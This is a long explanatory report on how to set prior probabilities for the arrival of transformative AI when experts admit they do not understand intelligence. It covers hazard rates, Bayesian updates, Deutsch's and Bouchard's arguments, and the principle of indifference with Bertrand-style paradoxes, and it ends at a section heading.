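# Setting priors on the arrival of transformative AI when experts say they do not understand intelligence

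## Priors, hazard rates and what experts say they do not understand

A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. Everyone who forecasts a technology starts from one, usually without writing it down. For most technologies the prior hardly matters, because evidence from prototypes, budgets and similar past cases soon outweighs it. Powerful AI is harder to forecast because nothing quite like it has arrived before, and many of the people who build today's systems say that they do not understand intelligence, their own systems, or both. Some listeners conclude that powerful AI is far off, some that it could arrive at any time, and some that only a very wide range of dates is defensible. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out formal rules for assigning probabilities in near-total ignorance, and forecasters have applied several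 of them to AI. To judge these conclusions and rules, a reader needs to know which event is being forecast, what exactly the experts say they do not understand, and a little probability.

### Which event

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more concrete test, which AI could pass in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is to be able to do, for roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016. The third is for an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance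 or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by its abilities rather than its effects, as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the same grantmaker, adds that the AI must cost no more than the human would. He also counts a collection of narrower programs working together as AGI. Karnofsky expected that AGI would very likely be transformative. But transformative AI need not be AGI, since a system that sped up a few important sciences and could do little else might change the world as much as steam power did. Forecasts of when the two will arrive are therefore not interchangeable.

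Neither threshold is sharp. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like in practice. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a similar-sounding "4th industrial revolution".

The philosopher Toby Ord compares forecasters to hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. The cloud represents AGI, and the clear air above it represents superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability. From the valley, "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" are clear ideas that help the hikers plan to rope themselves together for the first and bring cameras for the second. But as they climb, the haze thickens gradually, and they don't enter the cloud at any particular step.

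By September 2026, it was fairly unclear whether AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but Fortune (2026) reported him saying that it had come in bits and pieces. Information Age quotes his guess that people looking back in a couple of years will date it to "about this time". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived.

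AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists, and even on a single benchmark, a system's score can depend heavily on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The benchmark's makers had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

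Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with those early language models. For anyone who agrees, there is nothing left to forecast. Others interviewed for the same article think that current systems still lack something essential. This disagreement is a good reason to forecast transformative AI instead where possible, as Ord does, with thresholds such as a doubled rate of technological progress or half of all people permanently unemployable. Those thresholds are vague too, but a more measurable one, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the forecast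 depend on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which hardly matters to anyone planning for the change.

### Four ways of not understanding

The remark that "nobody understands this" can mean several things, and people who quote it often slide from one to another.

When experts say they do not understand intelligence, they can mean that nobody knows what it is. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Terence Tao*, that we are going through "a cognitive version of the Copernican revolution". He said that people used to put human intelligence at the centre, but now see other kinds with very different strengths and weaknesses, and have to revise their view of which tasks require intelligence. Agüera y Arcas does have a definition. He holds that intelligence is prediction, in bacteria as well as in brains and language models. But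 he and Manyika also write in *AI Is Evolving* (2025) that advances in AI are forcing a rethink of what intelligence is. In an early 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas compared the present to the age of steam before Ludwig Boltzmann, when engineers could build heat engines but nobody had the statistical physics to explain them.

A narrower question is why deep learning, the current method, works. It trains large neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers until their outputs fit the data. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how the networks improve as developers add size, data and computing power. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that the field has "no unified scientific framework that explains why or how" such networks succeed, and that practitioners still rely on methods found largely by trial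 and error. The obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. The network's design, the data, the goal and the rule for adjusting the numbers are all explicit, and researchers can record every number at every step.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory to come, and they compare the scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits correctly long before Newton explained them. *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their paper, finds pessimism about such a theory nearly everywhere, both among people who build AI and in universities. The lack of a theory matters to forecasters because an unexplained regularity may stop holding without warning. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists "What is intelligence really?" and "Why do scaling laws work?" as two separate mysteries.

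Researchers also do not fully understand how finished models work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He borrowed a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that engineers set the conditions and the mechanisms form by themselves. Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, but Amodei guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Researchers still lacked a full understanding when Astra was released. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every leading laboratory then had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing, and the safety researcher Alex Mallen was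 still saying of AI development that "you're sort of growing it".

Finally, the remark can mean that AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that they were discussing "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". He thought the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. Others name particular gaps. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that models can now take in the whole of *The Lord of the Rings* at once but still have nothing equivalent to long-term memory. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers in Musser's article, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

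Lists of missing ideas have a mixed record, though. In 2015 Agüera y Arcas led a Google team that worked on next-word prediction for phone keyboards. He didn't expect that task to lead to general intelligence, and as far as he knows, neither did anyone else. He assumed general intelligence would require some special structure nobody had found. After long conversations in 2021 with LaMDA, an early Google language model, he decided that the remaining progress was mostly a matter of scale.

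These admissions affect estimates of the arrival date in different ways. The admission that ideas are missing is the most directly relevant, because it concerns how much work is left. Developers who don't understand what happens inside their models may not know everything the models can already do, so transformative AI could be nearer than it looks. If nobody can explain the scaling laws, forecasters can't predict from first principles when they will fail. The lack of a definition of intelligence may not affect the date at all, if AI is like the steam engine, which was built before anyone understood thermodynamics.

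### Hazard, survival and the median wait

A forecaster who cannot name a year can still spread probability over the years. This report often describes that spread in two ways. The survival function gives, for each future date, the probability that the event has not happened by then. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Both terms come from the study of deaths and breakdowns, but they also apply to welcome events.

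Suppose the hazard is 2% a year and never changes. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.98, through two years 0.98 × 0.98, and through t years

S(t) = 0.98^t

After ten years S(t) is about 0.82, so the probability that the event has happened is about 18%. This is less than 20% because each year's 2% applies only to the cases where the event has not yet happened. The event is as likely as not to have happened once S(t) falls to one half, so the median wait is ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 years. The average wait is longer, 50 years, because a few very long waits raise it. Even after a century there is a 13% chance that the event has not happened.

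A median on its own can mislead. Told "34 years" in 2026, most people would picture something around 2060, yet the same forecast gives the event a one-in-three chance of happening within twenty years. Under a constant hazard, if ten years pass and nothing happens, the median wait from that point is still 34 years. That assumption suits the decay of an atom better than a research project, where we should learn something from ten years of failure about how hard the problem is, and ten years of progress should bring the goal closer. The formal rules differ largely in whether and how the hazard changes over time.

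### What people conclude from ignorance

Those who think transformative AI must be far off are in effect setting the hazard rate close to zero until someone supplies the missing understanding of intelligence. Agüera y Arcas held this kind of view in 2015. An Astral Codex Ten essay argues nearly the opposite, that someone who treats AI progress as a black box should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, and that anyone who says it will stop short of some alarming level should give a reason.

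In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky called "very high uncertainty" the only defensible position on when transformative AI will arrive, and said he had found no data or argument that should make anyone confident. He still estimated the probability of its arrival within twenty years as at least 10%, with moderate confidence, and at least 1%, with high confidence. A 10% chance of such a large event was enough to help make AI risk a priority for his organisation. Ord bases a similarly broad view of the timing on persistent disagreement among experts.

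All three positions are starting points, and evidence can overturn any of them. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson's prior is what this person should believe about when AGI will arrive. Someone who has used the systems knows far more and should move away from the prior accordingly. A prior is always relative to some particular evidence, and Davidson concedes that this one is not a prior in the strictest sense because it already takes account of decades without AGI.

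The passage of time alone can change an estimated hazard rate a lot. Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between a hazard of 10% a year and one of 0.5% a year, which makes the overall hazard a little over 5%. Twenty years then pass without transformative AI. The probability of that was about 12% under the first hypothesis and about 90% under the second, so the forecaster's confidence in the first should fall from 50% to about 12%, and the overall hazard to about 1.6%. The forecaster makes this update without learning anything about how AI works. Watching what the systems do would provide much stronger evidence, which may well point toward a higher hazard.

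## Does not understanding intelligence make its arrival late, early or neither?

The argument for a late arrival has three premises: people must understand intelligence before they can build it, they do not understand it now, and they will come to understand it only slowly. Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, so the argument depends on the other two.

### Building before understanding

Developers made deep learning work without a theory of why it works, as happened earlier with steam engines and crop breeding. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of English mines from 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the founding work of thermodynamics until 1824, and physicists settled its main laws only around 1850. Farmers had turned wild grasses into wheat and maize thousands of years before Gregor Mendel worked out the rules of inheritance in the 1860s.

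Other inventions did need theory first. Improving chemical explosives would never have produced the atomic bomb. Physicists first had to discover that uranium nuclei can split, and then work out that one split could set off others. The laser of 1960 grew out of Albert Einstein's 1917 account of how light can prompt atoms to emit more light. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computing, told the podcaster Joseph Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* that nobody in 1900 would have looked to the uranium atom if asked how the world would get its electricity in 2000.

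Progress without a theory seems to depend on whether a builder can tell that one attempt is better than another. A farmer can see which cow gives more milk, and a mine owner can weigh the coal an engine burns. Even a bad engine pumps some water, so its builder has something to improve. Understanding also comes in degrees. Newcomen's engine worked because air pressure pushed a piston into a partial vacuum, and natural philosophers had been studying air pressure for some seventy years by then.

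AI developers have a measure of this kind. They test how well a network predicts text outside its training data and how it scores on other tests, and better results have mostly come with broader abilities. The most serious defender of the view that understanding must come first denies that improving on this measure leads to AGI.

### Deutsch and the missing idea

That defender is Deutsch. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished in abridged form, he argues that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in six decades, and he blamed a mistaken theory of knowledge. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, rather than by deriving explanations from experience.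 Until researchers understand how a mind does this, Deutsch argues, they cannot say what an AGI program should do.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies this to machine learning. Developers usually define a testable objective and train a program to meet it. A thinking being chooses and revises its own objectives, so he expects that developers will have to abandon this technique. In a 2025 podcast, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he still called AGI the one kind of program that "we don't understand even in principle". To be persuaded that AGI was close, he would need to see a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than an impressive machine. *Why I no longer find Rationalist AI safety arguments*, by a follower of his, compares the hope that scaling will produce a mind to the old belief that meat turns into maggots, and concludes that AGI "will not sneak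 up on us".

Evolution is an awkward case for this view. Deutsch calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting anywhere, and nobody designed or understood that process. He objects to evolving an AGI inside a computer because the experiment would cause vast suffering, but he does not argue that it would fail. In an online discussion of his essay, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one participant offered human evolution as a case where blind search had worked. Another had argued that such a search needs some way to tell which of two failures is closer to success. Evolution shows that understanding is not strictly necessary, but it took billions of years, so it does not show that people who lack understanding can succeed quickly.

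Deutsch does not conclude that AGI must be far off, either. He reasons that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so this ability must come from the few genetic differences between them. "Just a single idea" may therefore be missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. This may understate the work because, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, chimpanzees could already have most of what intelligence requires, while a programmer would have to supply all of it. Deutsch does not estimate when somebody will have the idea.

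The mathematics of 2026 counts partly against Deutsch. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe how AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. They object that a real proof should give people insight and that these do not. If they are right, machines have achieved some of the hardest results in mathematics without anyone gaining the understanding that was supposed to come first.

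Deutsch could answer that people chose those problems. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would accept an AI as generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who, within a week of the Riemann proof, said that AI lacks creativity because it has never posed a question of that quality. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The charge does not fit Deutsch, who had treated the choice of problems as essential for years. But his test matters less for transformative AI, because a system that solves whatever problems people give it could bring about an industrial revolution without choosing any itself.

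### Less than one chance in a thousand

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argues for a late arrival in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, putting the probability of AGI by then at significantly less than 0.1%. Bouchard's definition is stricter than most, since it requires AGI to match people in reliability, adaptability, originality and how few examples it needs to learn. A follow-up post, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, emphasizes the last requirement. The program AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top league of StarCraft II, while a deliberately high estimate for a human professional is 23 years. Bouchard argues that developers cannot make up for learning more than 2,500 times slower than a human by adding computing power, because electricity would run out and because they lack the data for many skills, such as psychotherapy.

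In November 2025, the follow-up also asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field. The proofs of 2026 have since answered that question, but they don't rebut the point about learning speed.

If Bouchard is right that scaling will fail, AGI has to wait for a new approach, and Bouchard says there is "no telling" how long that will take. The follow-up adds that Bouchard would not object to people saying they have no idea when AGI will come. But a probability below 0.1% is a very specific claim about when it will come. If the hazard rate were constant, a 0.1% chance over seven years would imply a median wait of nearly 5,000 years. To justify the figure, Bouchard must also claim that a new approach, even if found tomorrow, would almost certainly take more than seven years to become a working AGI.

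Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged that claim in a comment. He wrote that in 2018 the approach behind today's language models consisted of a paper or two, and the best AI could not pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later, developers had put hundreds of billions of dollars into the approach, and the resulting models could pass doctoral exams. Bouchard replied that seven years had still not produced AGI, so even people who expected language models to reach it within two to seven more years should count at least nine years from first paper to AGI. The reply is fair, but one case that took at least nine years is weak evidence for odds of a thousand to one against it happening in seven.

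Bouchard also claims more than 95% confidence in the figure, which is not enough to support it. If there is a 5% chance that the figure is wrong, and even a 3% chance of AGI by 2032 in that case, that alone adds 0.15 percentage points to the overall probability.

### The burden of proof

Other sceptics say that a prediction as strange as AGI arriving soon needs very good evidence, which the people making it have not provided. These sceptics do not claim to know that AGI is far away. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) places a similar burden of proof on those who think AI will destroy mankind.

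In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky says this was his own first reaction and tries to work out why. He suggests that when a claim sounds too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to account for all the start-ups that did not become Google. That comparison supplies a prior, and the further the claim is from the prior, the greater the burden of proof.

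Karnofsky put the probability of AI that can automate essentially all the work of advancing science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He checked these figures against several comparisons, and economic growth was one of the less favourable. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while AI of this kind might make it double every year. He admits this makes him wary of dates before 2036. But over all of history growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He gives less weight to the complaint that people are always predicting AI will arrive soon. A review of old forecasts found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated it as a medium-term prospect.

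He also used Davidson's prior, which gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Moving from Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% takes a factor of about seven, which requires substantial but far from extraordinary evidence. Moving from 8% to 10% takes a factor of only about 1.3.

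Sceptics have a burden of proof too. Davidson's 8% over fifteen years, spread evenly, is nearly 4% over seven. Moving from that to Bouchard's 0.1% requires evidence strong enough to cut the odds by a factor of about forty. Someone who starts from the thought that our century is one among thousands will demand far more evidence from Karnofsky, and the argument is then about which comparison to start from.

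### No fire alarm

In 2017 many AI researchers were saying that AGI must be decades off because they had no idea how to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before it is done as fifty years before. He supported this with remarks that Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi made not long before the breakthroughs they doubted. To know that AGI was decades away, a researcher would have to know what was missing and how hard it would be to find, and people rarely know that until the problem is nearly solved.

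Yudkowsky adds two reasons why experts' impressions are a poor guide. The arrival date depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts have only average knowledge of the field and may be unaware of what the leading project has found. Experts also judge difficulty by their present tools. He estimated that by 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier.

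At one conference Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in language on which the best result was then 50 to 60%. Within months a system had reached about 70%. The prediction still held, but with much less room than the panellist had presumably expected. Yudkowsky also cites a survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated when there would be even odds that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 121 years away, but it fell to 44 years when the question asked about every task instead.

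The title refers to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a running AGI would create that kind of common knowledge about AI. The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra suggests that even a running AGI might not.

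Yudkowsky's examples are all of people who doubted something shortly before it happened. A fair test would also count everyone who doubted it decades beforehand, and he grants that people were also saying "fifty years" about AGI sixty years earlier. He shows that the remark carries little information about the date. Someone who thinks AGI is distant for other reasons can accept this without changing their mind.

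### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, named a related mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The safe uncertainty fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander says that people reasoned this way for years about when AI would arrive, forgetting that things sometimes happen soon even when nobody has any idea when they will happen.

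His target was Cowen's (2023) essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, which concerns what AI will do rather than when it will come. Cowen already regarded AI as a transformational advance. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about its long-term effects and considers every specific scenario, including human extinction, fairly unlikely. His example is printing, whose effects nobody foresaw at the start. He also warns that it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it will hold together, so people who think about the question for long enough tend to argue themselves into pessimism. He still cares about safety, and has funded work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

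Alexander looks for a sound argument in this and rejects three candidates. The first is that extinction is improbable because so few things have ever threatened it, but the answer depends on the comparison chosen. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, while more intelligent species have succeeded their ancestors about a dozen times and, by Alexander's count, wiped them out each time. The second is that extinction deserves 1% because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, but the outcomes are not equally likely. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, and nobody would feel safe after listing ninety-nine harmless reasons for its visit. The third is that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Some doctors made this mistake early in 2020, when they treated the lack of studies showing that the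 new coronavirus spread between people as a reason to think that it did not.

Cowen's argument about decisions is a better defence than any of these. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can foresee what would follow from halting it either, so uncertainty alone is no argument for a halt. He adds that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option. This position is coherent, but it does not support his claim that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast. Even if each bad scenario is improbable, the chance that at least one happens may not be small. Similarly, small yearly chances of transformative AI arriving add up over time.

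### "It could be next year"

People who take ignorance as a sign that AGI may be close also rely on an unstated premise, that if nobody can rule out AGI arriving next year, the chance of it is worth taking seriously. But nobody can rule out even an event with a probability of one in a million, and people who don't understand intelligence can't rule out AGI first arriving in 2150 either.

Some versions have more substance. Deutsch's single missing idea might occur to someone today. Byrnes expects superintelligence to seem to come almost out of nowhere, after a period in which the crucial work appears only in obscure papers. These are reasons not to count on a long warning, but the warning could be short even if the date is distant. To turn them into a forecast, we would need to estimate how often ideas of that quality appear, or how many obscure research programmes are under way and what share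 succeed.

Giving a probability also commits a forecaster to more than saying that AGI "could" arrive. Anyone who had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the following year, every year from 1956 to 2025, would have implied that the chance of so long a wait was less than one in a thousand. Saying "could be tomorrow, could be decades" may be honest, but nobody can plan by it. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of past inventions said this both when the invention was a day away and when it was decades away.

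### What the experts' testimony is worth

Experts' professed ignorance is evidence about when AGI will arrive, and its strength depends on how much more often they would profess it if AGI were far off than if it were near. Suppose, for illustration, that they would do so 90% of the time if it were far off and 60% of the time if it were near, and that a forecaster starts with a 20% probability of "near". Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI is near in 20, and experts profess ignorance in 12 of those. It is far off in the other 80, and they profess ignorance in 72 of those. AGI is therefore near in 12 of the 84 worlds where experts profess ignorance, so the forecaster's probability of "near" should fall to about 14%.

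The admission should therefore move the forecaster toward a later date, but only slightly, lowering the probability of "near" from 20% to 14%. With the same figures, hearing experts say that they did understand intelligence would raise that probability to 50%, because they would so rarely say it if AGI were far off. In practice, false claims are common enough to make the increase smaller, but this still somewhat supports Deutsch's idea of watching for a theory.

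The result depends heavily on how often experts would profess ignorance with AGI close at hand:

| Chance of professed ignorance if AGI is near | Bayes factor in favour of "far" | Probability of "near" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 3 | 8% |
| 10% | 9 | 3% |

The bottom row roughly fits someone who thinks that building AGI requires understanding intelligence, since somebody would have to reach that understanding before AGI could arrive, and would probably say so. The top row fits someone who thinks that developers can build AGI by trial and error. The dispute about steam engines and atomic bombs is in effect about which row to use, and a forecaster who cannot settle it could keep the whole range from 3% to 20%.

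Admissions of ignorance from people inside the leading projects would separate the two cases better than admissions from the field at large if those people always spoke freely, but they don't. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical essay on Ilya Sutskever's 2025 interview, notes that he forecast AI able to learn as people do within five to twenty years. When the interviewer asked how anyone might build it, he said he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely, and an outsider cannot tell that kind of silence from ignorance.

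Ten experts who say they do not understand intelligence may provide little more evidence than one, because experts read the same papers and use the same methods. If each had reached that view independently, their Bayes factors of 1.5 would multiply to about 58, and the probability of "near" would fall below half a per cent.

Deutsch would reject the whole calculation. In *Against Bayesianism*, another interview with Walker, he disputes the doctrine that rational people should always express their beliefs as probabilities. Bouchard also credits him with the argument that knowing a future technology would require already having invented it. These objections are a good reason to distrust 60% as a measurement. It is harder to avoid comparing what experts would say if the arrival were near with what they would say if it were far off, because anyone who cites their ignorance as a reason to expect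 a late arrival already assumes the two would differ.

An expert can truthfully say "we don't understand intelligence" in almost any year, so a forecaster would learn more by asking something more specific, such as what AI will still be unable to do in two years. The answer should change as AGI approaches, and everyone can check it when the two years are up.

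## Equal probability for every date and the paradoxes it runs into

A forecaster who thinks expert ignorance leaves the arrival date completely uncertain might give every date the same probability. This applies the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote down a version of the principle in 1678, and John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921.

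Gamblers apply the principle of indifference when they give each face of a die one chance in six. Relabelling the faces would change nothing the gambler knows, so the gambler has no reason to favour one. The principle has worked in physics too. James Clerk Maxwell predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density largely by deciding which arrangements of molecules were equally possible. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, recalls that the result seemed to contradict common sense until experiments confirmed it.

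The principle of indifference works for a die because everyone counts the same six faces, but it gives contradictory answers for continuous ranges such as dates, which can be divided up in more than one way.

### Chords and cubes

In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is one third if every endpoint on the circumference is equally likely, one half if every distance from the centre is, and one quarter if every midpoint inside the circle is. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference, which on this account can narrow the options without determining a single answer.

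Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, gives the example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. If every edge length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 centimetre is one half. The cubes with edges shorter than 1 centimetre are exactly those with faces smaller than 1 square centimetre. Face areas run up to 4 square centimetres, so if every area is equally likely, the probability of getting one of these cubes is one quarter. The same cubes have volumes below 1 cubic centimetre, and volumes run up to 8 cubic centimetres, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is one eighth.

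Switching from length to area adds no information about the factory, but squaring stretches the upper part of the range more than the lower part. Lengths from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 cover equally wide ranges, so a uniform prior over length gives them equal probability. The matching areas run from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 4, so the prior over area is not uniform.

A common response is that the question is incomplete until someone explains how the factory chooses its sizes. Van Fraassen replies that the principle was supposed to supply an answer when that information is missing. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel states the difficulty more formally in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. Nobody can treat infinitely many points one at a time, so the principle applies only once somebody has chosen a way of measuring which sets of points are equally large, and ignorance does not determine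 that choice.

### The wait for AI in three units

Suppose a forecaster knows only that transformative AI will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now. What is the chance that it arrives within ten years?

If every year is equally likely, the favourable waits cover 9 of the 999 years in the range, and the answer is about 1%.

Another forecaster might say that they don't even know the order of magnitude of the wait. Waits of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years then seem equally likely, so each range gets a probability of one in three. This gives equal probability to equal intervals of the logarithm of the wait.

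A third might say they have no idea how fast the field is moving. If researchers complete a constant fraction of the job each year, that fraction is one divided by the wait in years, so a ten-year wait means they complete a tenth of the job a year. Waits of one to a thousand years correspond to yearly rates between 0.001 and 1, and AI arrives within ten years if the rate is at least 0.1. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the probability that AI arrives within ten years is 0.9 divided by 0.999, or about 90%.

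| Quantity given equal probability | Its range | Chance of arrival within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in years | 1 to 1,000 | 1% | 500 years |
| Logarithm of the wait (base 10) | 0 to 3 | 33% | 32 years |
| Yearly rate | 0.001 to 1 | 90% | 2 years |

All three forecasters have the same information, and each can plausibly claim to treat the possibilities evenly. Yet the first is 99% sure that AI will not arrive within ten years, a strong opinion for someone who claims to know nothing. The third has an equally strong opinion in the other direction. Equal probability over rates produces a density over waits (a probability per year) that falls as one over the square of the wait. Gott's rule for predicting how long something will last from its age is based on the same shape.

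Some descriptions may still be better than others. The constant-speed picture, for example, rests on an assumption about how research works, which someone could show is wrong. But that argument would draw on knowledge of research as well as indifference.

### A prior that keeps its form

Jaynes thought people should apply indifference to problems rather than events. He argued that intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally likely, but that we can often tell when two problems are the same. Two people with the same information should then assign the same probabilities. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he imagines two observers whose watches run at different speeds, both trying to estimate how often some random event occurs. If neither knows anything about the time scale, their priors should have the same form.

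The argument works for waits as well. Suppose one forecaster measures the wait in years and another measures it in months, and neither has any idea how long it will be. Let f be the density that each applies to their own number. A wait of T years is a wait of 12T months, and a short stretch of dT years is 12 dT months long. Both forecasters must give that stretch the same probability, so

f(T) dT = f(12T) × 12 dT

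Nothing depends on the number 12. A forecaster could use weeks, decades or any other unit, so for every positive number k

f(T) = k f(kT)

Setting T equal to 1 gives f(k) = f(1)/k, so the density must be proportional to 1/T. A constant density fails the test because it would have to equal twelve times itself.

Under a density of 1/T, the probability of a wait between a and b years is proportional to ln b − ln a, which depends only on the ratio of b to a. Every tenfold range therefore gets the same probability, which makes this the log-uniform prior in the second row of the table. This prior also removes the conflict between waits and rates, because a wait between 1 and 10 years and the corresponding rate between 0.1 and 1 are each one of three tenfold ranges, so both get a probability of 33%.

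A log-uniform prior also gives consistent answers for the cubes, provided that the range excludes zero. Van Fraassen takes cubes with edges between 1 and 3 centimetres and asks how likely it is that an edge is shorter than 2 centimetres. A log-uniform prior over either length or area gives 63%. Squaring or cubing a quantity multiplies its logarithm by two or three, and that factor cancels when the probability is calculated.

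Jaynes also used the method to answer Bertrand's question. The question specifies neither the size nor the position of the circle, so the answer should not change if someone shrinks the circle or moves it slightly. Only an answer of one half meets both requirements. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then stood over a five-inch circle and tossed broom straws onto it. The lengths of the chords in 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

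But that success depends on tossing straws. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can yield any of the answers the principle of indifference gives, depending on how someone selects the chord. He also describes a simple experiment that supports a different answer from Jaynes's. No such experiment is possible for AI, because nobody can rerun the history of research to see which description fits.

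### Why the total is not one

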